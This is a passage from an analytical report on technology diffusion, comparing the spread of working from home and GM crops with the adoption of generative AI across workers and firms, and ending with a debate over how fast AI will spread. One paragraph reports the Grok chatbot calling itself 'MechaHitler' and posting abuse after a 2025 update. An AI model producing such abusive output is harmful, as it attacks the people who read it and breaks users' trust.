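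### Working from home

Before 2020 many office workers already had laptops and video calls, yet few worked at home. Americans spent about 5 to 7% of paid workdays at home in 2019, according to the workplace-software company Archie, which cites the researchers who run the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes. The survey's figure peaked at 61.6% around May 2020, according to the investment research firm Zacks. It was about 28% in September 2024 (WFH Research, 2024) and about 26% in July 2026.

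Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SWAA September 2026 Updates* that the lasting increase in working from home equals almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic pace. That pace was roughly half a percentage point a year, so someone who extended the trend in 2019 would have expected today's level in the late 2050s.

The fall from 28% to 26% is too small to show much by itself. FRED's *Work from Home Rate* (2026) shows the survey's monthly share ranging from 24.5% to 27.3% in the five months to March 2026. But the yearly average for people with degrees has declined slowly.

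| Education | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 31.4% | 20.3% | 20.3% | 19.1% |
| 1 to 3 years of college | 39.0% | 27.6% | 25.1% | 23.1% |
| Four-year degree | 54.5% | 37.2% | 33.8% | 30.8% |
| Graduate degree | 59.0% | 39.5% | 36.0% | 32.7% |

These figures come from an online survey, which Barrero and colleagues acknowledge may include too many people who are comfortable with technology. The 2019 figure comes from time diaries, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference in method could hardly explain such a large increase.

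"Norms change slowly" would have been a good rule for working from home in almost every year except 2020, but the change that year mattered more than the changes in all the other years combined. As with remote medical visits, the pandemic forced people to try something that many of them then wanted to keep. In Granovetter's terms, it pushed nearly everyone past their threshold at once, so nobody had to be the first in their office to ask to work from home.

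The new level of working from home is a compromise. Workers who have done it would like about half a day more each week than they get, while employers' plans have roughly matched actual practice since mid-2022. The forced trial made a large change possible, but managers still influenced how much of it lasted.

### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting soybeans genetically modified to survive weedkiller in 1996. According to US Department of Agriculture figures, the crop covered 17% of soybean land in 1997 and 68% in 2001, and later levelled off at about 94%. A logistic curve with that ceiling gives a growth rate of about r = 0.62 a year, or about seven years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. That rate is within the range for hybrid corn.

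The European Union approved an insect-resistant maize for cultivation in 1998 and then approved no new genetically modified products until 2004. That maize is still the only genetically modified crop European farmers grow commercially, and most of it is grown in Spain. Since 2015, national governments have been able to ban crops the EU has approved, and more than half of them did so that year.

Profit explains part of the difference. Europe grows little soy, and the insect that the modified maize resists is a serious pest only in some regions. In Spain, where the insect does a lot of damage, farmers planted the modified seed on around a third of their maize land when its use peaked. This fits Griliches's explanation of hybrid corn. But profit can't be the whole explanation, because governments would have had little reason to ban a crop that no farmer wanted to plant.

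Public trust was also lower in Europe. The first shipments of modified soybeans arrived in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The new seeds saved farmers money but gave shoppers no benefit they would notice. In Britain, the supermarket chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and larger chains followed within about a year. As each chain removed them, it became riskier for the others to keep selling products that contained them.

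A forecaster in 1996 who used the adoption of earlier farm technologies to predict the spread of genetically modified crops would have been about right for the United States and badly wrong for most of Europe. But Europe's refusal was only partial. The EU still imports large quantities of genetically modified soybeans for animal feed, so counting only the crops grown in Europe would miss most of their use there.

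People don't always get used to new things. In vitro fertilisation alarmed many people when the first baby was born in 1978 and is now routine, but people in most of Europe have not got used to genetically modified crops in nearly three decades. People can also stop accepting something familiar, as happened with smoking in public.

### Do societies refuse profitable technologies?

Societies have sometimes refused technologies that someone expected to profit from. In 1978 Austrians narrowly voted against starting a completed nuclear power station. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 and kept the ban for about half a century. Many countries prohibit cloning to produce a human baby.

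These cases show that refusal is possible, but not how common it is, because refused technologies, like failed ones, are mostly missing from the historical record. Suppose that societies refused 20 out of 100 profitable technologies, and that historians recorded 90% of the adopted ones but only 25% of the refused ones. The record would contain 72 adoptions and 5 refusals, which implies a refusal rate of 6.5% instead of 20%. Someone who set out to collect examples of restraint would instead overestimate the rate.

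It is also hard to decide what counts as profitable. If a technology is judged unprofitable because nobody sold it, the claim that societies never refuse profitable technologies is true by definition. Supersonic flight is an ambiguous case because it was so expensive that a ban may have cost airlines little. Genetically modified crops are better evidence because American farmers showed that the seeds were profitable.

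Refusals also vary in duration and scope. The weaker claim that people somewhere will usually adopt a profitable technology is more consistent with these cases, but it doesn't help much in forecasting AI use in a particular country or profession.

Restrictions on a technology would also be easier to keep if little of its benefit were lost. Europe could avoid growing genetically modified soybeans and still buy them from abroad. A country could similarly restrict AI in its own law firms but import legal work done with AI elsewhere. A company can also withhold a model it could sell, which limits deployment without any decision by the public.

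### Public resistance to AI

In a 2026 column that Gestión published in Spanish, the journalist Sarah O'Connor reports an American poll on how fast AI use is advancing. Of registered voters, 60% thought the pace was too fast, 30% about right and 6% too slow. The column does not name the pollster or quote the question, and small differences in wording can change such results.

People who think AI is spreading too fast may also still use it. In Barrero and colleagues' survey, the share of people who use generative AI has risen since December 2024, both for work and outside it. Many people may want slower change but use AI because their colleagues or competitors do, and others may use it happily while wanting more regulation. Polls about the pace of AI are therefore weak evidence of whether individuals will adopt it, but better evidence of whether a politician could gain votes by restricting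 it.

If Kuran's model applies, it also matters whether the 60% know how many people agree with them. If they think few others share their concern, they may stay quiet, and opposition could grow quickly once that belief changes. O'Connor argues that people's tolerance for rapid change depends on how well they can cope with it, and that governments could help them cope through training and a stronger safety net. If so, attitudes measured today are a poor guide to attitudes under different policies.

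In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues more broadly that society now resists change more than it did in earlier eras. He describes AI as in the first five years of a 50-year process of diffusion. He points out that earlier industrial revolutions brought ordinary people cheaper clothes, indoor plumbing and better light, whereas the benefits of AI are mostly indirect for anyone outside office work. He also thinks that AI has inherited public anger at large technology companies, and he fears that its growth could stall as American nuclear power's did.

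Lambert doesn't measure inertia in different periods, and some evidence is against him. Newer technologies have generally reached countries sooner after their invention than older ones did, and working from home spread faster than almost anyone would have predicted, although it took an emergency. His point about indirect benefits has better support. Office workers wanted to keep working from home after it gave them more time and comfort, while European shoppers had little reason to defend genetically modified crops that brought them no visible benefit.

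The comparison with nuclear power also fits some parts of AI better than others. A reactor needs a site, a licence and years of political support, so opponents have many chances to stop it. Data centres, which Lambert describes as central to the current backlash, are vulnerable to opposition in some of the same ways. Opponents would find it much harder to stop people from using a chatbot on a phone they already own.

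## Has AI so far spread along the old curves?

About three in five working-age Americans use generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Americans adopted it faster than they did the personal computer, but they use it for only a small part of their work. Whether AI has spread at the old pace therefore depends on whether one measures how many people use it or how much of their work they use it for, and on the starting date.

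### How many people use it

The Real-Time Population Survey asks about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 each quarter whether they use generative AI, at work or elsewhere. Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists who run the survey, report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* that 61.8% used it in the second quarter of 2026, up from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024. The share rose by 9.9 points in both the year to the third quarter of 2025 and the year to the second quarter of 2026. Such steady growth is normal near the middle of an S-curve and gives little indication of where the curve will flatten.

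Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks several surveys, also gives 62% for May 2026, but the figure appears to come from the same survey. Nearly 90% of users say they use the tools every week, but only about a quarter say they use them every day.

Use at work is lower. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. Gallup's polling has also found continued growth, but a survey by Hartley and colleagues found a recent decline. The Stanford lab does not explain the difference.

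The level of AI use is less certain than the trend. In a June 2025 draft, Bick, Blandin and Deming put overall use in late 2024 at nearly 40%, but their current series gives 46% for the same quarter. They have evidently revised their estimate by more than half a year of growth.

### How much people use it

Workers used generative AI during 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% around late 2024, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who had used it for their job in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%.

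If users and non-users work equally long weeks, new users account for roughly three quarters of the increase in AI-assisted hours. Under that assumption, the share of all work hours that were AI-assisted equals the share of workers who used AI that week multiplied by the share of their own hours in which they used it. The share of workers who used AI each week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, an increase of 39%. The share of their hours in which they used it rose from about 14.5% (4.1 / 28.2) to 16% (6.3 / 39.2), an increase of only about 11%.

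The time AI saves at work has also grown, from a low level. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* estimates that AI saved 1.6% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% in the first quarter of 2026. The latter is a little over 50 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. The estimates are based on asking workers who used AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken by other means, so the rise is more informative than the level.

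Other surveys suggest even lighter use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. More than two thirds regularly used AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The 16% of hours calculated above would be more than six hours of a 40-hour week. Two things may explain the difference: executives may use AI less than their staff, or workers may count a whole hour as assisted when they asked AI a single question in it.

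### Widespread but shallow

Low average use could mean that a few occupations use AI heavily and the rest ignore it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) tested this with nearly 14,000 workers in four waves of the survey between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government-sponsored database, and asked which ones the worker performed and which ones AI regularly helped with.

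| Share who use AI | Occupations above this level | Tasks above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | More than 80% | More than 40% |
| 50% | 40% | Fewer than 3% |
| 70% | 16% | None |

Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". Even where nearly everyone in an occupation uses AI, different people use it for different parts of the job. In the survey, 87% of computer and information research scientists use AI, but the rate is only 61% for the most commonly assisted task in the whole survey, reading documents to gather technical information.

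Generative AI was useful for many tasks from the start, but for each task, many of the people who could use it don't. Early tractors, by contrast, could do only a few jobs but spread quickly within them.

A person's job therefore only partly predicts whether they use AI. Researchers have built several "exposure scores", which use the content of a job to predict how much AI could affect it. These scores explain 5% to 53% of the variation in use across occupations. In one of the larger errors, common scores predict that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% do, perhaps because they handle private records. Special education teachers use AI about twice as much as predicted.

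Experience seems to matter more than age, education or sex. Workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and workers whose jobs suit it are also more likely to use it at home. Bick and colleagues suggest that people have to learn how to use AI only once and can then apply that skill elsewhere. If so, depth of use should keep growing even if the number of users does not. Keen people may instead have started earlier and used AI for more things, but that would not easily explain why workers whose jobs suit AI are more likely to use it at home. Use per worker has grown slowly so far, so any effect of learning has been modest or has been offset by newer users who use AI less.

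### The comparison with computers and the internet

Bick and colleagues count years from the launch of each technology's first mass-market product, which for generative AI was ChatGPT in November 2022. On that basis, they found that AI spread at work as fast as the personal computer, and that its overall use, including at home, spread faster than that of PCs or the internet. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also says that people adopted AI faster than the PC.

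Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, measure AI adoption from February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. They call GPT-2 the first usable product and ChatGPT the start of a mass standard. For computers, they date the same two stages to 1977, when the Apple II and two rival machines went on sale, and 1981, when IBM introduced its PC. Their figures for use at work can be used to compare the different starting dates.

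| Technology | Starting point | Share of workers using it, by years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | 25% at 7 years, 37% at 12, 46% at 16 |
| Computers | IBM PC, 1981 | 25% at 3 years, 37% at 8, 46% at 12 |
| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | 16% at 2 years, 26% at 5, 42% at 6 |
| Generative AI | GPT-2, 2019 | 33% at 5½ years, 45% at 7 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 33% at under 2 years, 45% at 3½ |

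If adoption is counted from ChatGPT, generative AI is well ahead of the internet, which had reached between 16% and 26% of workers after three and a half years. The two are about level if the count starts from GPT-2. AI is ahead of computers from either starting date, as long as they are compared at the same stage of adoption.

ChatGPT seems the better starting point for a question about ordinary users. GPT-2 was a research model that people had to run with their own code, and OpenAI at first withheld the full version, whereas someone who bought an Apple II could plug it in and use it. But a late starting date leaves out the years in which a technology was becoming usable, and those years were part of the wait for earlier technologies. Esposito and Zhang report that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened in 1896. That was 22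 years after Edison's power station of 1882.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare how long each technology took to climb between the same two levels. The share of workers using generative AI rose from 33% to 45% in about a year and three quarters. If computer use grew evenly between the survey dates, the same climb took about five years, from 1987 to 1992. Internet use jumped from 26% to 42% between 2000 and 2001, faster than AI has grown, and then stayed at 42% until at least 2003. By this measure, AI has spread at work about three times as fast as computers did, and its speed falls within the internet's range.

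The computer figures may even overstate PC adoption. The Census Bureau asked workers whether they used a computer, so the 25% in 1984 probably includes people who used mainframe terminals rather than PCs.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such comparisons leave out how many hours people spend with each technology and how much more a PC cost than access to a chatbot. Allowing for both, they think it quite possible that people have adopted generative AI more slowly than they adopted PCs. Their data came from 2024, when AI assisted at most a few per cent of work hours.

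The newer figures only slightly weaken the point about hours. The share of work hours assisted by AI has risen by about half, to 6.3%. These surveys have no comparable figure for 1984, but if 25% of workers used a computer then, they would have had to spend a quarter of their time on it, or about ten hours a week, to match that share. Typists, bookkeepers and programmers could easily have exceeded that, while managers with a spreadsheet might not have. So although AI is clearly used by a larger share of workers than computers were in 1984, it may not account for a larger share of work hours.

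A low price helps a technology spread quickly, so the speed of AI's spread is real. But a low price also makes each new user weaker evidence that the technology is worth much. A firm that paid well over a thousand dollars for a computer in the early 1980s expected to use it, whereas someone can try a free chatbot out of curiosity, much as millions of people registered for online courses they never opened.

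Payments are a stricter test of adoption. Podnikatel.cz's *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI* reports official figures showing that 31% of Czech firms used AI to produce text, code or speech, and 17% paid for cloud tools based on generative AI, so at most a little over half of the firms using it paid for such tools. In the United States, FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in an index run by the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. The index covers only Ramp's customers, who are not a random sample of American firms, but among them AI use has moved well beyond free trials.

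The Ramp index also tracks individual AI suppliers separately from AI adoption overall. The share of businesses paying OpenAI rose through most of 2025 and then levelled off, while overall adoption kept rising and Anthropic overtook OpenAI. An S-curve fitted to OpenAI's customers alone would have shown a ceiling that did not apply to AI as a whole.

### Why surveys of firms give 18%, 41% and 78%

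*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys from late 2025 whose results on AI at work appear to differ widely.

| Survey | What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, December 2025 | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Share of workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
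| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Share of workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

Suppose an economy has one firm with 1,000 employees and nine firms with 10 employees each. Only the large firm uses AI, and 300 of its employees use it. AI adoption in this economy is then 10% if measured by the share of firms that use it, 28% by the share of workers who use it, and 92% by the share of workers whose employer uses it.

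The real American economy is similarly lopsided. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI. Allen thinks such differences in what the surveys count are probably the main reason for the gaps.

But weighting by employment explains less of the gap than this suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms surveyed by the bureau between November 2025 and January 2026 used AI, and that weighting each firm by its number of employees raised the figure to 32%. That accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. The other 46 must come from differences in the questions, the people who answer them and the firms that take part.

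The 32% of workers at firms that use AI is also too low if 41% of workers use it themselves. A firm counts as a user even if only one employee uses AI, so the first share should be larger than the second. The Census survey leaves out government and people who work alone, but they are probably too few to explain the difference. Many workers must therefore be using AI at firms that do not report it.

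Allen suggests several reasons. About 10 to 11% of respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Others may think the question refers only to substantial use, which the survey originally aimed to measure. Some employees use AI without telling their managers, although Allen doubts that this is still a major factor. Executives, on the other hand, may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI, which would raise the 78% figure.

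Esposito and Zhang note that the 24% of firms using AI in October 2026 is close to the share of workers who used computers seven years after the first PCs. But this compares firms with workers, and the example above shows that adoption rates for the two can differ widely in the same economy.

### A new question and a higher figure

The Census Bureau has asked firms about AI since September 2023. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% by October 2025.

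The bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". A manufacturer that used AI to write advertisements but not to make its products could now answer yes. In the first survey with the new question, which covered the two weeks to 16 November, 17.3% of firms answered yes, rising to about 18% by the end of the year.

Little of that rise can have come from new use. Under the old question, the share had grown by 3.9 points in a year, or about a third of a point each month. Growth at that pace would explain less than one of the roughly seven points, and the rest came from the change of wording. The effect also differed by industry. Reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing but by 47% in professional services, where Allen finds that more firms had already answered yes to the narrower question. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the bureau judged the change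 large enough to start a new series. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to accelerate suddenly when it did not.

The old series also seemed to show AI use levelling off. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated in late 2025 that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop among the largest businesses. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that, under the new question, use by the largest businesses rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, averaged over six surveys. The wording differs, so the later rise does not prove that the earlier dip was false, but a forecast that use had peaked would have been wrong within months.

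*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, Kent Applied's tabulation of the Census results, puts the share of all firms using AI at 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Growth sped up during the year. The share rose 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to 19 April and 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks.

The bureau changed its question again on 19 October, this time because of a presidential order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains in brackets that it was formerly called AI. The first two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, the second for the two weeks to 1 November. The new name does not seem to have changed the answers much, but two surveys are too few to rule out an effect of about a point.

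### What firms expect, and what existing users do

Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. According to TechInformed, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared what firms told the Census Bureau with what happened six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by only 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

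Firms' more recent expectations were, if anything, too low. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By 1 November, more than 23% were using it.

Executives in the surveys that Stanford tracks expect much less change. Between May and July 2026, they predicted that only a net 4% of firms would start using AI over the next three years. Most firms in those surveys already use AI, so fewer are left to adopt it. Most future growth would then have to come from firms using AI more.

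There is some evidence that this is happening. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. It measured use in output tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had joined by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold, so they account for about half of the increase.

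This is far faster than the growth in work hours assisted, which was about half over a longer period. ChatGPT Enterprise customers are an unusual group, and all the researchers were employees or paid contractors of OpenAI. Tokens also measure something different from hours. If a new model writes answers twice as long, the token count doubles even though nobody uses it more often. But hours of use would not rise if a worker got twice as much done with AI in the same hour.

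### Which old patterns fit

In several respects AI is spreading much as earlier technologies did. Adoption has spread faster than intensive use, as it did when factory owners bought electric motors but kept their old shafts and belts. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The graduates are not typical of small businesses, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than the 86%.

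Large organisations have also adopted AI first, as they did with hospital records. The public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and spent more on research than those that did not. The pattern is weaker among the smallest firms. In October 2026, 23.3% of American firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine.

The gaps in AI use between countries also look similar to those Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. They say that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

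The slow start of the S-curve is missing, however. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the first and latest figures for American adults, has a growth rate of about r = 0.40 a year. Extended backwards, it implies that 29% of adults were using generative AI on the day ChatGPT came out, when the true share was far smaller. Assuming an earlier starting date does not help, because the same curve implies 8% in February 2019, when hardly anyone outside research had heard of GPT-2. Use must have jumped in the first year or two and then grown more slowly. In the Bass model, that happens when many people adopt without waiting for others.

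Assuming a slow start would have produced a forecast much too low for 2023, and extrapolating the initial jump would have produced one much too high by 2025. Since 2024, growth has been fast but not exceptional. If the ceiling is 100%, the data give a speed of 0.40, which means adoption takes 11 years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. If the ceiling is 80%, the speed is 0.57 and the same stretch takes just under 8 years. Both durations are within the range for hybrid corn.

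The ceiling is still unknown, because the figures for adults fit a ceiling of 80% about as well as one of 100%. The delay in productivity gains cannot yet be judged either. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years, though on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Both answers are consistent with either a J-curve or a technology that brings little benefit.

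The surveys also cannot yet show how quickly firms are adopting agents. During the period that Chatterji and colleagues studied, almost all enterprise use was still ordinary ChatGPT. The best current measure of depth is the share of hours in which workers say they used AI. An agent that works overnight adds nothing to that share, so even a large shift towards agents might barely change it.

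## Which causes of delay has AI removed, and which remain?

Most of the obstacles that kept people from trying earlier technologies are weak or absent for AI, but most of those that kept organisations from changing how they work remain. This fits survey findings that AI use is widespread but shallow. AI has also faced limits that hardly affected computers and the internet, such as a shortage of computing power and developers holding back their own models.

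### What no longer slows adoption

An office worker can use a chatbot on a phone or computer they already own, whereas a factory owner who switched to electric motors had to buy equipment and rearrange the building. A chatbot is also useful to its first user, so its adoption doesn't depend on having enough other users, as the telephone's did.

The purchase cost has fallen too, at least for light use, since anyone can try a free version or pay by the month. Training takes less time because people give instructions in ordinary language. They still have to learn which answers to distrust, and Narayanan's slides list learning curves among the limits on adoption.

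People can now also start using AI without their employer's permission. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, contrasts two ways AI has entered hospitals. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted a prediction tool held long meetings, paid the supplier millions of dollars, hired experts to connect the tool to its systems and sent doctors to training sessions. Today a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing.

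These changes speed up adoption by individuals much more than by institutions. Suppose a hospital needs 6 months to install a diagnostic tool, then 3 to train staff, then 18 to test it on its own patients and finally 9 to change how wards respond to its alerts, for a total of 36 months. Removing installation and training would still leave 27. A doctor with a chatbot skips all four steps and starts the same day, but without testing whether its advice is safe for those patients.

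### What still slows organisations

Redesigning work takes as much thought as it ever did. The economist Avi Goldfarb gives this as a reason why hospitals were slow to adopt AI (*Health care has been slow to adopt Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in CPSO Dialogue, the magazine of Ontario's medical regulator). Hospitals have only a weak incentive to buy a tool that detects sepsis slightly earlier, some of the time, because it improves their existing care only a little. The larger gains require new ways of organising care.

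Suppliers have begun to help customers adopt AI. OpenAI sends engineers to work inside customers' businesses. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites its work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on recommendations for using pesticides. Such help can speed up adoption, but the need for it shows that a capable model alone was not enough.

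Errors also delay adoption. The Mozilla Foundation's *In 2025 AI adoption will continue to lag innovation* gives the example of software that writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient. AI has long been able to transcribe speech, but these tools sometimes invent things that nobody said, so even a simple application needs checks by people who know the field.

Liability gives organisations a reason to keep those checks. Suppose a lawyer takes 60 minutes to summarise a contract. AI can write the summary in one minute, but the lawyer, who is responsible for mistakes, needs 20 minutes to check it. The total time falls from 60 minutes to 21. A model that wrote the summary instantly would save only one more minute, so further gains depend on faster checking or on somebody else accepting the risk.

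Licensing also limits which decisions AI can make alone. A patient can ask a chatbot about symptoms, but in most places only a licensed clinician can prescribe a drug. The use of AI for advice can therefore spread quickly while AI still makes almost no decisions alone.

### The case for a lag of decades

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that high-stakes uses will lag far behind what AI can do. Part of their evidence comes from about 50 systems that use machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting, for example, whether they will commit a crime, make an insurance claim or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables. More complex methods were rare, and none of the systems used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

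They attribute much of this lag to safety, because models that are harder to understand are also harder to test for every situation that might arise. Their main example is a tool from the hospital records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

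A tool can miss most sepsis cases and still give mostly false alerts. In a made-up example, 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis and the tool catches a third of them, which gives about 23 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 15% of the other 930 patients, it gives about 140 false ones. About six in seven alerts are then false, and doctors will soon start to ignore them.

Regulators enforce some of this caution. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion to remain the norm wherever errors have serious consequences. They say their forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing, because the limits lie outside the AI systems.

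The evidence from old statistical methods is weaker than the evidence from the sepsis case. An agency may keep using regression because newer methods predict no better, which would mean it has no useful innovation to adopt. All 50 systems also make predictions about people, which chatbots were not designed to do.

### The reply that bold adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative organisations, whereas the most aggressive adopters will determine the speed of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of them started using AI without waiting for their institutions, and some lawyers' use became public only when they cited cases that AI had invented.

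The essay's most striking example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an update in 2025, it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Neither the company nor its users acted as if every error had to be ruled out before the chatbot could be used.

The figures for doctors and lawyers show that professionals can adopt AI quickly, but not how much they rely on it. The figure for lawyers is also surprisingly high. Going from 19% to 79% in a year requires a speed of about r = 2.8 on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, which is seven times the speed for American adults since 2024. Part of the jump may come from a change in the question or in who answered, as happened in the Census Bureau's survey of firms.

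The AI Futures Project is also less interested in average adoption. In its scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It points out that 51% of government employees in one survey used AI at least several times a week, and that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. If a few powerful users determine AI's effects, slow adoption by hospitals and courts would barely delay those effects, though it would still matter a great deal to a forecast of AI use across the economy.

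### Where the two forecasts differ

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pace? | Organisations that must answer for errors | The boldest users and companies |
| How does AI enter medicine and law? | Through tested products, often decades after the invention | Through professionals who already use chatbots |
| What would much more capable AI change? | Little, because the main limits are outside the technology | A great deal, because AI would help to overcome the limits |

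Both sides make concessions. The AI Futures Project accepts that some organisations will resist AI for as long as they can, that there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, and that industrial uses face more barriers, especially if they need robots or rebuilt factories. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that language models have made some products, such as translation software, much easier to build. In a May 2026 essay, they also note that an attacker can misuse AI without the slow process of organisational adoption.

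Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project less about today's chatbots than their debate suggests. Both sides could be right if most doctors consult AI but almost no hospital lets it decide on treatment. A better test of their views is the share of serious decisions that AI makes without a person checking each one. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that this share will stay low for decades, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to become powerful enough to make such limits on its use irrelevant, possibly within ten years.

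Bold adopters can set the pace of adoption only if they can act alone and cautious rivals lose by waiting. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, software engineer Steve Newman's analysis of the original essay, suggests Uber as a model. Uber ignored taxi laws and grew so quickly that slower competitors suffered. A law firm that drafts documents with AI can immediately undercut other firms, but a company that wants to run driverless cars needs a permit, and one bad accident can end its business.

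### Driverless cars

Ford and Lyft both made predictions about autonomous cars in 2016 that did not come true. Ford promised a fully autonomous car for ride-hailing services by 2021, and Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that autonomous vehicles would provide most of the company's rides within five years.

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now runs a public robotaxi service, though it is still small. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing it to 14 cities. In October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to Electrek's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

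Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes secret (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), so the most detailed evidence comes from its filings with California's regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, one for every 750 or so Californians.

Waymo's rides were up 50% on a year earlier, a speed of about r = 0.41 if the service is still far below its ceiling. If it has reached 1% of its eventual level, it would take about 6 years at that speed to reach 10% and another 11 to reach 90%. But growth has been slower since the spring. Weekly rides in September were only 8% above April's peak, a pace of about 20% a year, partly because Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months.

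The reason driverless cars were delayed so long supports Narayanan and Kapoor. They compare the cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improve with practice, but developers can't let them make millions of mistakes on public roads. Each round of testing can therefore be only somewhat larger than the last, and that process took more than two decades.

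The history of Cruise, Waymo's main rival, is also evidence against the idea that the boldest company determines the pace of deployment. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded quickly in San Francisco until October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

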